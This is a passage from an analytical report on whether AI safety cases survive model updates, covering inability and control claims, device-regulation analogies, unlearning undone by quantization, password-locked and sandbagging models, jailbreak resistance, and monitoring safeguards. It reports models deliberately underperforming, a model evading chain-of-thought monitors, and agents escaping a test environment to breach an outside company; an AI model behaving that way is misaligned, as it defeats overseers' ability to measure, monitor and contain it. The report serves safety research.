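A developer can decide in advance how much doubt it will accept before it stops inheriting the safety case and assesses a version in full. Suppose it will accept an expected rate of 20 harmful events per million uses. Under the assumptions above, the expected rate is 13 after one untested update and 23 after two, so the developer would need a full reassessment before releasing the second. If it instead runs 3,000 clean trials on each version, and one fault in ten would be hidden from those trials, it can release 16 updates before a seventeenth would exceed the limit.

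These figures depend on estimates that nobody can make precisely. But a developer that writes them down has to stop inheriting the safety case at some point, which it might never find a reason to do if it judged each update separately.

Reassessment should happen sooner if the measured difference from the fixed reference exceeds its bound, if the developer learns of a change that bears directly on the claim, or if someone finds a mistake in the reference version's safety case. The EU's Code of Practice likewise has a rule for a reference model that loses its status.

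The full reassessment must also use new methods. Repeating the usual tests on a larger scale will not reduce any built-up doubt about faults those tests miss. The developer needs methods that could reveal such faults, such as testing by outsiders who choose their own approach, or an examination of the model's internals.

### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

American medical device regulation is a long-running real-world test of inherited safety claims. Under the 510(k) route, a manufacturer can market a device by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, called the predicate. The predicate may have reached the market the same way, in a chain that can go back to devices sold before the present system began in 1976.

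*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh and colleagues, 2013) traces one such family tree, that of the ASR XL, a DePuy hip implant that the FDA cleared in July 2008 without a clinical study. It identifies 95 different devices in the implant's ancestry, going back more than five decades. Congress had intended high-risk devices like this one to go through premarket approval, which requires clinical data, but had let some of them use the 510(k) route temporarily. At the end of 2012, 19 types of high-risk device were still using it. Many predicates cleared through this route had never been assessed for safety and effectiveness.

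Two months after the FDA cleared the implant, Australia's national joint registry reported that patients who had it needed repeat surgery unusually often. In 2010, the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients with the implant needed repeat surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the implant in Australia in 2009 and worldwide in 2010. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR XL ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* (2011) gives 23 August 2010 as the date the company started the recall.

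Several premises of the inheritance argument failed together. The original claim was missing, because equivalence shows only that a device is no less safe than its predicate, and nobody had shown that the earliest predicates were safe. The review also compared the device's features separately with those of earlier devices. According to Ardaugh and colleagues, the ASR XL combined a porous surface that bone could grow into, metal-on-metal contact and unusually large heads, and no earlier device had all three. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it inherited one claim from a model with the same weights and another from a product with the same tools, without assessing those weights with those tools.

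Problems with earlier devices did not necessarily count against later devices that relied on them. A manufacturer could use a voluntarily recalled device as a predicate, unless the FDA had formally removed it from the market or a court had ruled against it. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, quotes Ardaugh and colleagues as saying that a clinical trial might have revealed the high rate of repeat surgery, which was evident in the Australian data after nine months.

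Ardaugh and colleagues chose a device that had failed, so their study doesn't show how often the 510(k) route goes wrong. The 95 ancestors also form a branching tree, so any single line of descent has fewer steps. But even a few steps can link very different devices. *Left to Their Own Devices* describes a test, cleared in 2008, that works out which organ a tumour came from. Its predicate was software that helps diagnose autoimmune disease, and that software's predicate was a system that screens for illegal drugs. All three compare a sample with a database, so each step had some basis, but experience of drug screening is no evidence that a cancer test is accurate.

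Reconstructing these histories afterwards is slow. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced the ancestry of 77 meshes cleared between 2013 and 2015. The researchers had to go through individual summaries to find 771 links between devices and their predicates, and some summaries didn't identify the predicate. An AI developer can avoid this work by recording where each inherited claim came from and when someone last tested it directly.

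### Approving a range of changes in advance

In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will check them. The regulator approves the plan before any of the changes exist. Feng and colleagues describe an early version, which the FDA proposed for discussion in 2019. The manufacturer would submit one document listing the planned changes and another giving the procedure for keeping the device safe and effective. After approval, it could make those changes without asking the FDA each time.

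The advantage over 510(k) is that the regulator can consider the whole range of permitted changes at once. If the plan defines the range by distance from the original device, permitted updates cannot add up to a change outside it, however many there are. A certified region of weights works on the same principle, although for devices the evidence that the whole range is safe usually comes from testing and engineering judgement.

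A plan does not prevent gradual decline by itself. The FDA's 2019 proposal did not specify how manufacturers should test updates, and Feng and colleagues wrote their paper to fill that gap. An approved plan can allow updates to get steadily worse, as they did in the simulation, if it compares each one only with the previous one. Manufacturers also have a reason to list as many kinds of change as they can, because any they leave out will need a separate review.

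A frontier AI developer could write a plan of this sort for its smaller updates. The plan might allow new system prompts, quantization down to a stated precision, and fine-tuning on listed kinds of data. It might exclude new tools and any training on dangerous subjects. It would require fresh trials and a comparison with a fixed reference for each update, and would limit the number of updates before a full reassessment.

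A useful plan needs limits on how the updated model behaves as well as on what the developer does to it, and a way to restore the previous version quickly if its behavior exceeds those limits. OpenAI withdrew an o4-mini update that was meant only to improve the length of answers. A plan that considered only the purpose of the change might have allowed that update.

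## Inability claims: when a model still cannot do the harm

An inability claim seems to be the easiest kind of safety claim for a successor to inherit. Developers can measure what a model can do more directly than what it would choose to do, and only gains in ability matter, since a successor that has become worse at cyberattacks doesn't threaten the claim. A small update also rarely teaches a model much. But it can help the model make better use of what it already knows, as the 26-byte update did in mathematics, and abilities gained this way cause most of the problems with inheriting an inability claim.

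*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through an inability claim for cyberattacks. It starts from the easiest route to harm, because a model that can't help with that is unlikely to help with anything harder. In its example, the model would have to help a "technical non-expert" perform as well as a cybersecurity apprentice at finding or exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find a string of text hidden in a computer system, stand in for this work. People of different skill levels attempt the same exercises without the model, which shows what score would be worrying. The developer then tests the model and argues that the testers got its best performance.

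After a small update, the route to harm, the tasks and the human scores usually remain valid, and only the model's own score is in doubt.

### Margin, elicitation and tools

Suppose the predecessor scored 30 on a set of such tasks, and the claim fails if a model reaches 50. If the developer has good reason to believe the update adds at most 5 points, it can expect the successor to score at most 35, which leaves a margin of 15.

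Now suppose the predecessor could really have scored 45, but the testers never found the prompt that brought out its best work. The sum becomes

30 + 15 + 5 = 50

and the margin is gone, although the measured score and the update are the same as before. The update might also remove whatever was hiding the ability. The visible score would then jump by 20 points, even though the update had taught the model no more than 5 points' worth. A record of past updates that each moved the visible score by less than 5 would give no warning of this.

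Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance. Goemans and colleagues note that it can fall short because testers don't try hard enough or because the model is sandbagging, meaning it deliberately underperforms. To avoid the first problem, testers improve the prompts, add tools and scaffolding, and fine-tune the model on the task until further effort brings little gain. Even then, a hostile state may have better training examples than the testers do, so Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the threshold conservatively. If experts think real danger begins at a score of 65, a threshold of 50 allows for 15 points of hidden ability.

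The developer also has to elicit capabilities from both versions equally well. It may miss a real gain if it tries less hard with the successor, and if it uses newer and stronger methods on the successor alone, an apparent gain may come from the methods. The developer should therefore test both versions with the best current methods. If the predecessor then scores 45 instead of 30, the old safety case was too optimistic, and the developer needs to re-examine every successor that relied on it.

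New tools and extra inference compute (the computing power that a model uses while it answers) can raise the score without changing the weights. A tool that adds 10 points would use up half of the original 20-point margin, before counting any effect of the update. These gains can't always be added to the update's own effect, because a tool that is useless to a weak model may be very useful to a slightly stronger one. The developer therefore has to test the updated model with the tools and compute that users will get.

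### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" test

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the AI Act, includes a rule based on this kind of comparison. The European Commission published the code in July 2025. The relevant part, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, allows developers to do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". Developers judge this separately for each large-scale risk, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

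A safe reference model meets three conditions:

1. The developer has taken the model through the Code's full risk assessment, found the risk acceptable and sent its report to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees such models. A model that was on the market before the Code came out qualifies without this step.
2. The developer knows enough about the model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code presumes this for a developer's own models.
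3. The developer has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is unacceptable.

The new model has to meet three conditions of its own:

1. After looking for ways in which the model could cause harm, the developer foresees none that differs materially from those for the reference model.
2. On up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk, every score is no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard a minor increase that does not materially raise the risk.
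3. The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is higher.

The developer must also include a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete everything it skipped.

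The status exempts the developer from arranging independent outside tests before release, giving outside evaluators free access afterwards, and publishing a summary of its report on the model. If the status covers every risk that the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly report updates that the Code otherwise requires for a company's most capable models. It must still run its own evaluations, monitor the model in use, and explain to the AI Office why the model qualifies. Without a published summary, the public may never learn which models rely on the test.

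*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, illustrates the rule with Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. If a company trains all three at once, shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has very little extra work to do for them. The test suits smaller models in the same family better than upgrades, because an upgrade normally scores higher than the model it replaces. A smaller model can still fail on a single score, as Haiku 5.5 might have done with its better predictions about RNA.

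Of the inheritance argument's four premises, the test best covers the one about the setting. The developer has to look for new risk scenarios, and under the Code, additional tools, more inference compute and changed uses can be reasons to redo the assessment. If the developer deliberately makes such a change and it undermines the original justification, the developer must complete the new assessment before release.

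To support the premise that the original claim was sound, the Code requires a full assessment of the reference model, but the AI Office only has to receive the report, not approve it. The exception for older models resembles the American rule that let devices sold before 1976 serve as the starting point for later ones. This exception matters less each year because a successor must score no higher than its reference model. A model from before July 2025 can therefore be the reference only for models that are weak by present standards.

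The limit on the measured difference is vague because the Code does not say how large a "negligible" error can be. Suppose a new model has exactly the same abilities as its reference model, and the developer runs 20 independent benchmarks. Each score is about as likely to come out higher as lower, so all 20 would come out no higher only about once in a million attempts. In practice, whether the new model meets the limit therefore depends on how much error is allowed. The developer could specify that amount by fixing an equivalence margin in advance.

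The Code relies on benchmark scores and the absence of any known harmful difference to support the bridging premise. That is reasonable for an inability claim if the benchmarks test the dangerous skill and the testers elicit it well. Even lightweight benchmarks must meet the Code's general standard for evaluations, which requires testers to match the elicitation efforts of likely misusers and the tools that users will have. Relying on known differences is less satisfactory, because a developer that looks less carefully will find fewer. Outside evaluators could correct this, but the status exempts the developer from using them.

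The Code also leaves unclear whether a model that qualified by comparison can become the reference model for the next one. If it can, minor increases that a developer was allowed to disregard at each step could add up. The six months allowed for dealing with a failed reference model is also a long time at the current pace of releases. A company that launches a model every three weeks could release about eight more in that time, though a separate rule requires it to act sooner if it finds the risk unacceptable.

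### Small changes that bring abilities back

Developers sometimes try to make a model incapable of harm by removing knowledge after training, which is called unlearning. The usual methods train the model to give worse answers about the unwanted material while preserving its performance on everything else.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that simply storing an unlearned model's weights at lower precision could restore much of the knowledge it was meant to lose. They applied unlearning to models that had learned BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. With methods that protected general performance, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they should have lost. After quantization to 4 bits per weight, they retained 83%. Quantization to 8 bits changed little.

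Quantization can undo unlearning because it rounds the model's weights. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 200. At 4 bits, the permitted values are 25 apart, so everything between −12.5 and 12.5 rounds to 0. If unlearning moved a weight from 10 to 12, both values round to 0 and the change is lost. At 8 bits, the permitted values are about 1.6 apart, so 10 and 12 round to different numbers. Unlearning methods keep their changes small to avoid damaging the rest of the model, so 4-bit rounding erases many of them.

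In one of the tests with the novels, the original model scored 99.8 at reproducing passages and the unlearned model scored 13.0. After 4-bit quantization, the unlearned model scored 75.6, not far below the quantized original's 85.3. Quantization barely changed the score of a comparison model fine-tuned without the novels, which went from 14.3 to 13.6. So quantization restored knowledge that the unlearning had suppressed.

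Two later papers support the result. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the same explanation, and *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) found a smaller but still large effect on the news articles, where retained knowledge rose from about 13% to 54%. Both propose methods that resist the effect. Zhang and colleagues had already tried larger changes, made only in the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge. This kept much more of the knowledge suppressed after quantization, but the results depended heavily on the settings, and in one case the model's score on a test of factual knowledge fell to zero.

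These experiments used news and fiction, so their percentages are not estimates for weapons knowledge. They do show why quantization is not automatically a clean difference. An unlearned model differs only slightly from one that has the ability, so another slight change can restore that ability. A safety case should therefore record whether the predecessor never had an ability or lost it through later training.

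A few training examples can have a similar effect. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They then fine-tuned these models without the password to see how easily the hidden ability would return. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, recovery took a few hundred examples.

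The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. Demonstrations from a weaker model often left performance well below the hidden level, however many the researchers used. They point out that this weakens evaluations such as the one Anthropic ran on Claude 3, which fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. A developer that tries to elicit a successor's capabilities by training it on its predecessor's answers may underestimate them for the same reason.

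Examples from one subject often unlocked the model's hidden ability in others, even when each subject had its own password. Examples from an area where the model had never hidden its ability were not very effective. Reinforcement learning also often worked when the researchers had no demonstrations but could recognise a right answer. It failed when the model hardly ever produced one.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests, and another team tried to identify those two. Using transcripts, prompts and the models' internals, the second team classified only one of the five models correctly. When it could also train the models, it classified two correctly. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every sandbagging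 model, but demonstrations of tasks the models were not sandbagging on did not help.

Some honest models also improved after the demonstration, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was deliberately underperforming. This hardly matters for an inability claim, because the developer needs to know how well the model can perform, whatever the reason it performed worse before. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training for removing possible sandbagging, even though it is less reliable for detecting it.

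Both sets of experiments used models that researchers had trained to hide an ability, and such an ability may be easier to recover than one hidden for other reasons. In a small experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, models that had learned to hide the ability from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to unlock, though still not many. If the same happens in real models, an ordinary update that happens to include a few examples close to the dangerous task could unlock an ability that nobody had seen, even though the update would be among the smallest by any measure of size. The best protection is to fine-tune a copy of the predecessor on good demonstrations during the original assessment, so that the recorded score already includes what a few examples can bring out.

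### Knowledge that the model never learned

An inability claim is better supported if the developer kept the dangerous knowledge out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by pretraining models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Their stricter filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list drawn from papers on risky biology, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A gentler version sent some of the flagged documents to a small classifier for a second check. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

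The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on tests unrelated to biology. On biology questions that can serve as a harmless proxy for weapons knowledge, they scored at about chance when they had to rate each answer separately. They did better when they could compare the options, perhaps because multiple-choice questions contain clues. For example, always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right.

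O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the filtered models on text about the filtered subjects. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. The researchers also ran a milder test that is just as informative about inheritance, fine-tuning the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. The filtered models' knowledge of the risky subjects did not change, but circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a trained model's processing of harmful material, quickly stopped working.

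Such experiments provide some of the evidence needed for the bridging premise. The earlier calculation depends on L, the most a risk score can move per unit of change. Fine-tuning directly on the missing ability is an attempt to measure how fast the score can rise in the worst direction. If thousands of steps on the dangerous subject restore only part of the ability, a few hundred steps on customer service are unlikely to restore more. A developer could run this test once on the predecessor and use the result to limit later updates.

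The result is an estimate rather than a bound, because a better fine-tuning method might be faster. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. The fine-tuning text was less than 0.1% of the 550 billion tokens used in the original training. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue that removing information does not by itself guarantee slow relearning, and that the missing data may explain little of the durability seen in the *Deep Ignorance* models. If they are right, a developer cannot infer resistance from the filter alone and has to test the model against a range of methods.

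Other work from 2026 is more favourable. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens from the training signal instead of whole documents. According to *DETER* (2026), which studies another way to suppress knowledge during pretraining, token filtering became more effective as models got larger. The largest model had 1.8 billion weights, so it is uncertain whether the trend continues to frontier models. Results from other kinds of model are mixed. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left some viral genomes out of its training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that fine-tuning Evo 2 on those genomes improved some of its risky abilities.

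Filtering protects a successor only if the developer also filters the data for every later update. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* suggests that a developer could put filtered material back fairly efficiently by further training, since most of the benefit of filtering comes early in pretraining. A developer could use this to make a special version for trusted biologists, but a single careless batch of data could also teach the public version some of the filtered material.

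A search tool threatens an inability claim more directly. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about risky biology and gave the models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models performed well because they lacked the facts but could still read and reason. Circuit breaking made it harder for models to use the passages, so it complements filtering, but no combination of the two withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. O'Brien and colleagues observe that someone with a search tool could also look up the answers without a model, which limits the added harm. Still, an inability claim for a filtered model without search doesn't carry over to the same model with search.

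Filtering training data also seems to work for knowledge but not for inclinations. Models trained without toxic text do not reliably resist attempts to make them toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because toxic behaviour requires no precise facts, whereas technical knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents.

### Why inability claims are running out

In 2024, developers' main safety argument was that their models were incapable of causing a catastrophe, according to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024). Buhl and colleagues expected this argument to hold only temporarily, since systems that keep improving will eventually cross dangerous thresholds. Clymer and colleagues likewise matched types of argument to the power of the AI, with inability for the weakest systems and control and trustworthiness for stronger ones.

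By the middle of 2025, inability claims were becoming harder to make. Google DeepMind wrote that within the next few months, a revision of Gemini 2.5 Pro could reach the company's critical level for helping novices cause harm. Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution.

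None of these companies said that its model had definitely crossed the line. An inability claim fails earlier, when the developer can no longer show that the model is below the threshold. Uncertainty about elicitation therefore makes the claim fail sooner. Suppose each release adds 4 points to a measured score of 30, the threshold is 50, and the developer allows 10 points for ability that its tests missed. The worst-case score is 44 after one release, 48 after two and 52 after three, so only two successors can inherit the claim. If better elicitation cut the allowance to 4 points, three successors could inherit it, and the fourth would reach the threshold.

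Inability claims can fail at different times for different users and kinds of harm. A model may be able to help a novice but add nothing to what a team of experts can do, or it may be dangerous in cybersecurity but harmless in virology. An inability claim can also hold longer for small, cheap models than for the frontier models they accompany. But if a predecessor has crossed a threshold, or might have, its successors cannot inherit an inability claim, and the developer has to rely on safeguards or on the model's own conduct.

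## Control claims: when safeguards outside the model still hold

A control claim relies on safeguards outside the model and already assumes the model may be hostile, so an update that worsens the model's values does not by itself invalidate the claim. An update can invalidate it by making the model better at getting around the safeguards or, if the safeguards rely on reading the model's reasoning, by making that reasoning harder to follow.

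GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, seems to have better values than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but less legible reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. But Astra was less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. When testers instructed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The update therefore strengthened the case for an alignment claim but weakened any control claim that relies on reading the chain of thought.

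The model's values are irrelevant to a control claim only if the developer tested the safeguards against a determined opponent. If the predecessor just behaved well during the tests, its good behaviour is part of the evidence, and a change in values can undermine the claim. Values also matter in any model that serves as a safeguard. Clymer and colleagues point out that a developer who uses a "watchdog" model to monitor another model needs a separate alignment claim about the watchdog. An update to the watchdog can therefore defeat a control claim about a model that hasn't changed.

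### What a control claim depends on

A control claim depends on the model's abilities, its permissions, the strength of the safeguards, and how quickly people respond to an alarm. A developer has to check all four after an update.

Control claims hold only while the model's abilities stay below what the safeguards can handle. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that these claims will eventually fail for the same reason as inability claims, which also depend on the model's abilities staying below some threshold. The developer has to argue that its red team finds better attacks than the model could, which is difficult once the model is about as capable as human experts.

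The strength of a safeguard can be hard to predict from one model to the next. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that his team at the UK AI Security Institute took about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets a model to answer requests its developer has tried to block, for one model and over seven hours for another released six months later. Davies attributes such gains mainly to companies' investment in safeguards. In data from a public competition, a model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted attack, so a developer can't assume that a more capable successor will resist better.

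A result for one kind of harm also may not apply to another. One model resisted requests about biological misuse for about five hours, but resisted other harmful requests for only about 10 minutes. Davies's team eventually defeated every system it tested, and its methods keep improving, so a measurement of a safeguard's strength goes out of date even if nobody updates the model.

A model's permissions can change while its weights stay the same. In late September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An always-on agent has more opportunities to cause harm than a chatbot that answers one question at a time, so a control claim for the chatbot does not cover the agent.

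Human response matters because a faster model leaves people less time to act. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's targets for monitoring its own models. The system should raise an alert within 30 minutes, and staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30. OpenAI tested its monitoring on the record of a July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped from a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In that test, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the alert came about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach.

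If staff then took their full 30 minutes, they would stop the agents about an hour after the escape. A successor that did the same things 30 times as fast would reach Hugging Face at about that time. The replay was also an easier test than a new incident would be, because OpenAI already knew what had happened.

### An example safety case for misuse

The same reasoning applies when the opponent is a user. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, imagine an AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer claims that with safeguards, the assistant does not raise the expected harm above a set threshold. Three smaller claims support this:

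1. The assistant could push the risk over the threshold in only one way, by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
2. With the safeguards and the company's procedures in place, the risk from that route stays below the threshold.
3. The safeguards stay in place and remain effective.

The first of these is an inability claim about every other route, so the developer has to check it again whenever the model's abilities grow. Most of the developer's work goes into the second. The developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests and uses separate classifiers to check requests and answers. It also checks users' identities, bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests, pays people who report jailbreaks, and retrains the assistant and classifiers every day on the jailbreaks it has found.

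To measure these safeguards, experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a red team tries to get answers to them. The developer records how much time each member spends for each request answered. It doesn't ban the red team's accounts during this test, but adds the time that a ban would have cost, which a second team measures separately. An "uplift model" then converts the results into an estimate of yearly harm, using this relation:

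p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests answered, Q is the number a novice would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the extra time needed to evade the safeguards. The functions p_pre and p_post give the novice's chance of success after a given time, without and with safeguards respectively. With safeguards, the novice reaches the same chance of success E(r) days later.

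Suppose a novice needs 120 answers for a 10% chance of success and would make 2 requests a day. Without safeguards, getting those answers takes 60 days. If evading the safeguards adds another 90 days, the total is 150 days. The safeguards' benefit depends on how long novices are willing to keep trying. If hardly any would continue beyond 100 days, hardly any would get all 120 answers.

The table shows which figures a developer can keep after an update.

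| Figure | Where it comes from | After an update |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts per year, harm per success, time novices will spend | Expert judgement | Keep, unless the update attracts new users or opens a new route to harm |
| Chance of success without the assistant | Expert judgement | Keep, but revise as other tools improve |
| Chance of success with the unprotected assistant | Tests of dangerous capabilities | Measure again |
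| Requests per day with the unprotected assistant (Q) | Tests of dangerous capabilities | Measure again |
| Time needed to evade the safeguards, E(r) | Main red team | Measure again |
| Time lost per account ban | Second red team | Keep while the identity checks stay the same |
| Time before risk crosses the threshold if the safeguards collapse | Simulation using the figures above | Calculate again |
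| Time the developer needs to respond | Company procedures | Keep, but rehearse |

The assistant's weights change every day in this example, so the developer would release about 30 updates in a month. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues have the red team keep working while the assistant is in use, rather than relying on one measurement to cover every update. The developer also promises to reduce the risk within a month if the estimate rises towards the threshold.

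One piece of evidence in the example could expire sooner than the others. The developer argues that the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in use, partly because language models can't fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. This is an inability claim about 2025 models, and newer models recognise tests more often. Anthropic updated its claim about its models' covert capabilities in September 2026.

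### External classifiers and trained refusals

Refusals are part of the model, so strictly speaking they don't belong in a control claim. They can change with every update to the weights, while a classifier outside the model stays the same until someone replaces it.

OpenAI's practice largely follows this distinction. When it updated GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT in August 2026, it kept the outer safeguards it had developed for the July version but tested the new model's refusals with them switched off. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives scores on difficult prompts for several successive versions. For gore, GPT-5.5 Instant gave acceptable answers 60.4% of the time at launch, 79.7% after an update in May and 82.7% after another in June. The new GPT-5.6 Sol, which replaced it, scored 76.5%. For sexual content, the score fell from 97.0% to 91.4%, and OpenAI relied on an additional safeguard outside the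 model. Refusals got worse again in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi) quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted both models' refusals after their resistance to jailbreaks declined.

An unchanged external classifier gives the same output for the same text, whichever model it protects, so its accuracy on a fixed set of texts stays the same. But the successor may write differently from its predecessor, and the classifier would then have to classify texts unlike those it was tested on. This is a bigger problem for classifiers that check the model's answers than for those that check only users' requests.

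Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) rely on this kind of carry-over in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They compared two of Anthropic's classifier systems, although one protected Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the other Claude Opus 4. They argue that the mismatch makes little difference because earlier work found that a system's resistance to attack depends mainly on its classifiers. That premise is reasonable for comparing classifiers, but it is not enough to support a claim about harm. Their tests count an attack as successful on a question if the answer scores at least half as well as an unprotected model's answer. An answer that just meets this threshold may be more dangerous if it comes from a stronger model.

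### A stronger model behind the same safeguards

Suppose the successor gives better answers, so the novice in the earlier example needs only 60 of them for a 10% chance of success. Making 60 requests takes 30 days. The safeguards are the same, and evading them still takes 0.75 days per request, or 45 days in total. The novice now needs 75 days instead of 150, which is less than the 100 days some novices are willing to spend. To bring the total back to 150 days, the developer would need safeguards that take 2 days per request to evade, more than two and a half times as long as before.

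The developer would also have less time to react. In a simulation by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, the risk crosses the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appears, so a developer that responds within one month has two months to spare. If a stronger model halved the three months, the same developer would have only about two weeks to spare.

Jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse, which provides some unplanned protection. Cunningham and colleagues tested Opus 4 on a set of difficult science questions, and its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one jailbreak and to 32.3% under another. A stronger successor could lose just as much accuracy and still give answers good enough to be dangerous.

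For these reasons, a control claim needs a margin measured in terms of harm as well as a failure rate for the safeguards.

### Upgrading the model and the safeguards together

With Astra, OpenAI changed both the model and its safeguards. Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes stronger refusals, monitoring and access limits to match. On one set of jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Earlier measurements of the model and the safeguards don't apply to this new combination.

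OpenAI checked that Astra resisted the jailbreaks it had found in earlier models and also began a new round of red-teaming. The new round matters more, because resisting old attacks shows only that old weaknesses are gone. Old attacks also bias comparisons between versions. According to the system card, OpenAI built its fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to do worse on it. To check whether Astra's resistance was more general, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking model it had not used to train Astra.

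The developer also has to test the new model and the new safeguard together, because separate tests can't show how many harmful requests get past both. Suppose that out of 1,000 harmful requests, the model alone would answer 100 and the classifier alone would miss 50. If the two kinds of failure are independent, about 5 requests get past both. But if the 50 that the classifier misses are all among the 100 that the model would answer, all 50 get through.

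Even a joint test may find too few failures for a useful comparison. Red-teamers made about 569,000 attempts against the Anthropic system that protected Opus 4 and found five serious weaknesses. They made about 198,000 attempts against the later system that protected Sonnet 4.5 and found one. At the earlier rate, they would have expected between one and two. If the attempts are independent, the later result is compatible with any rate up to about 2.7 times the earlier one, so it doesn't show whether the new combination is stronger or weaker. The count also depends on who does the testing, since experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the earlier system and no one in the programme had.

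Where possible, the developer should upgrade the model and the safeguards one at a time. It could add the new safeguards to the old model first, measure how well they work in use, and then change the model. If the new model is too dangerous to release with the old safeguards, the developer can still test that combination internally to find out which change had which effect.

### Safeguards built from the model they watch

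Some safeguards read the model's activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes text. In the system that protected Sonnet 4.5, a probe (a very simple classifier) read Sonnet's activations in every conversation and sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a separate classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combined the two scores, weighting the probe's at 55% and the classifier's at 45%. OpenAI also added activation-reading classifiers to GPT-5.6 Sol.

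An update to Sonnet can change what its activations mean, so the probe may become less accurate even if the probe itself stays the same. The separate classifier would then protect less well, because it sees only the conversations that the probe passes on. Before releasing the update, the developer has to check the probe on the new weights and probably retrain it. Probes take little compute to run, but testing them properly takes a lot of work, and the red team spent about 1,736 hours on this system.

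Models from the same family can also share faults. If a developer trains a new base model and builds both the assistant and its watchdog from it, a gap in the training data could make both fail on the same requests. Clymer and colleagues suggest training watchdogs on different data and testing whether their mistakes coincide.

Some evidence suggests that a shared origin need not mean shared mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the scores of a probe on Sonnet 4 and an external classifier were less correlated than those of two external classifiers. Combining the probe with the classifier also worked better than using either alone. These results apply to one version of the model, and an update could make the probe's and classifier's mistakes coincide more often.

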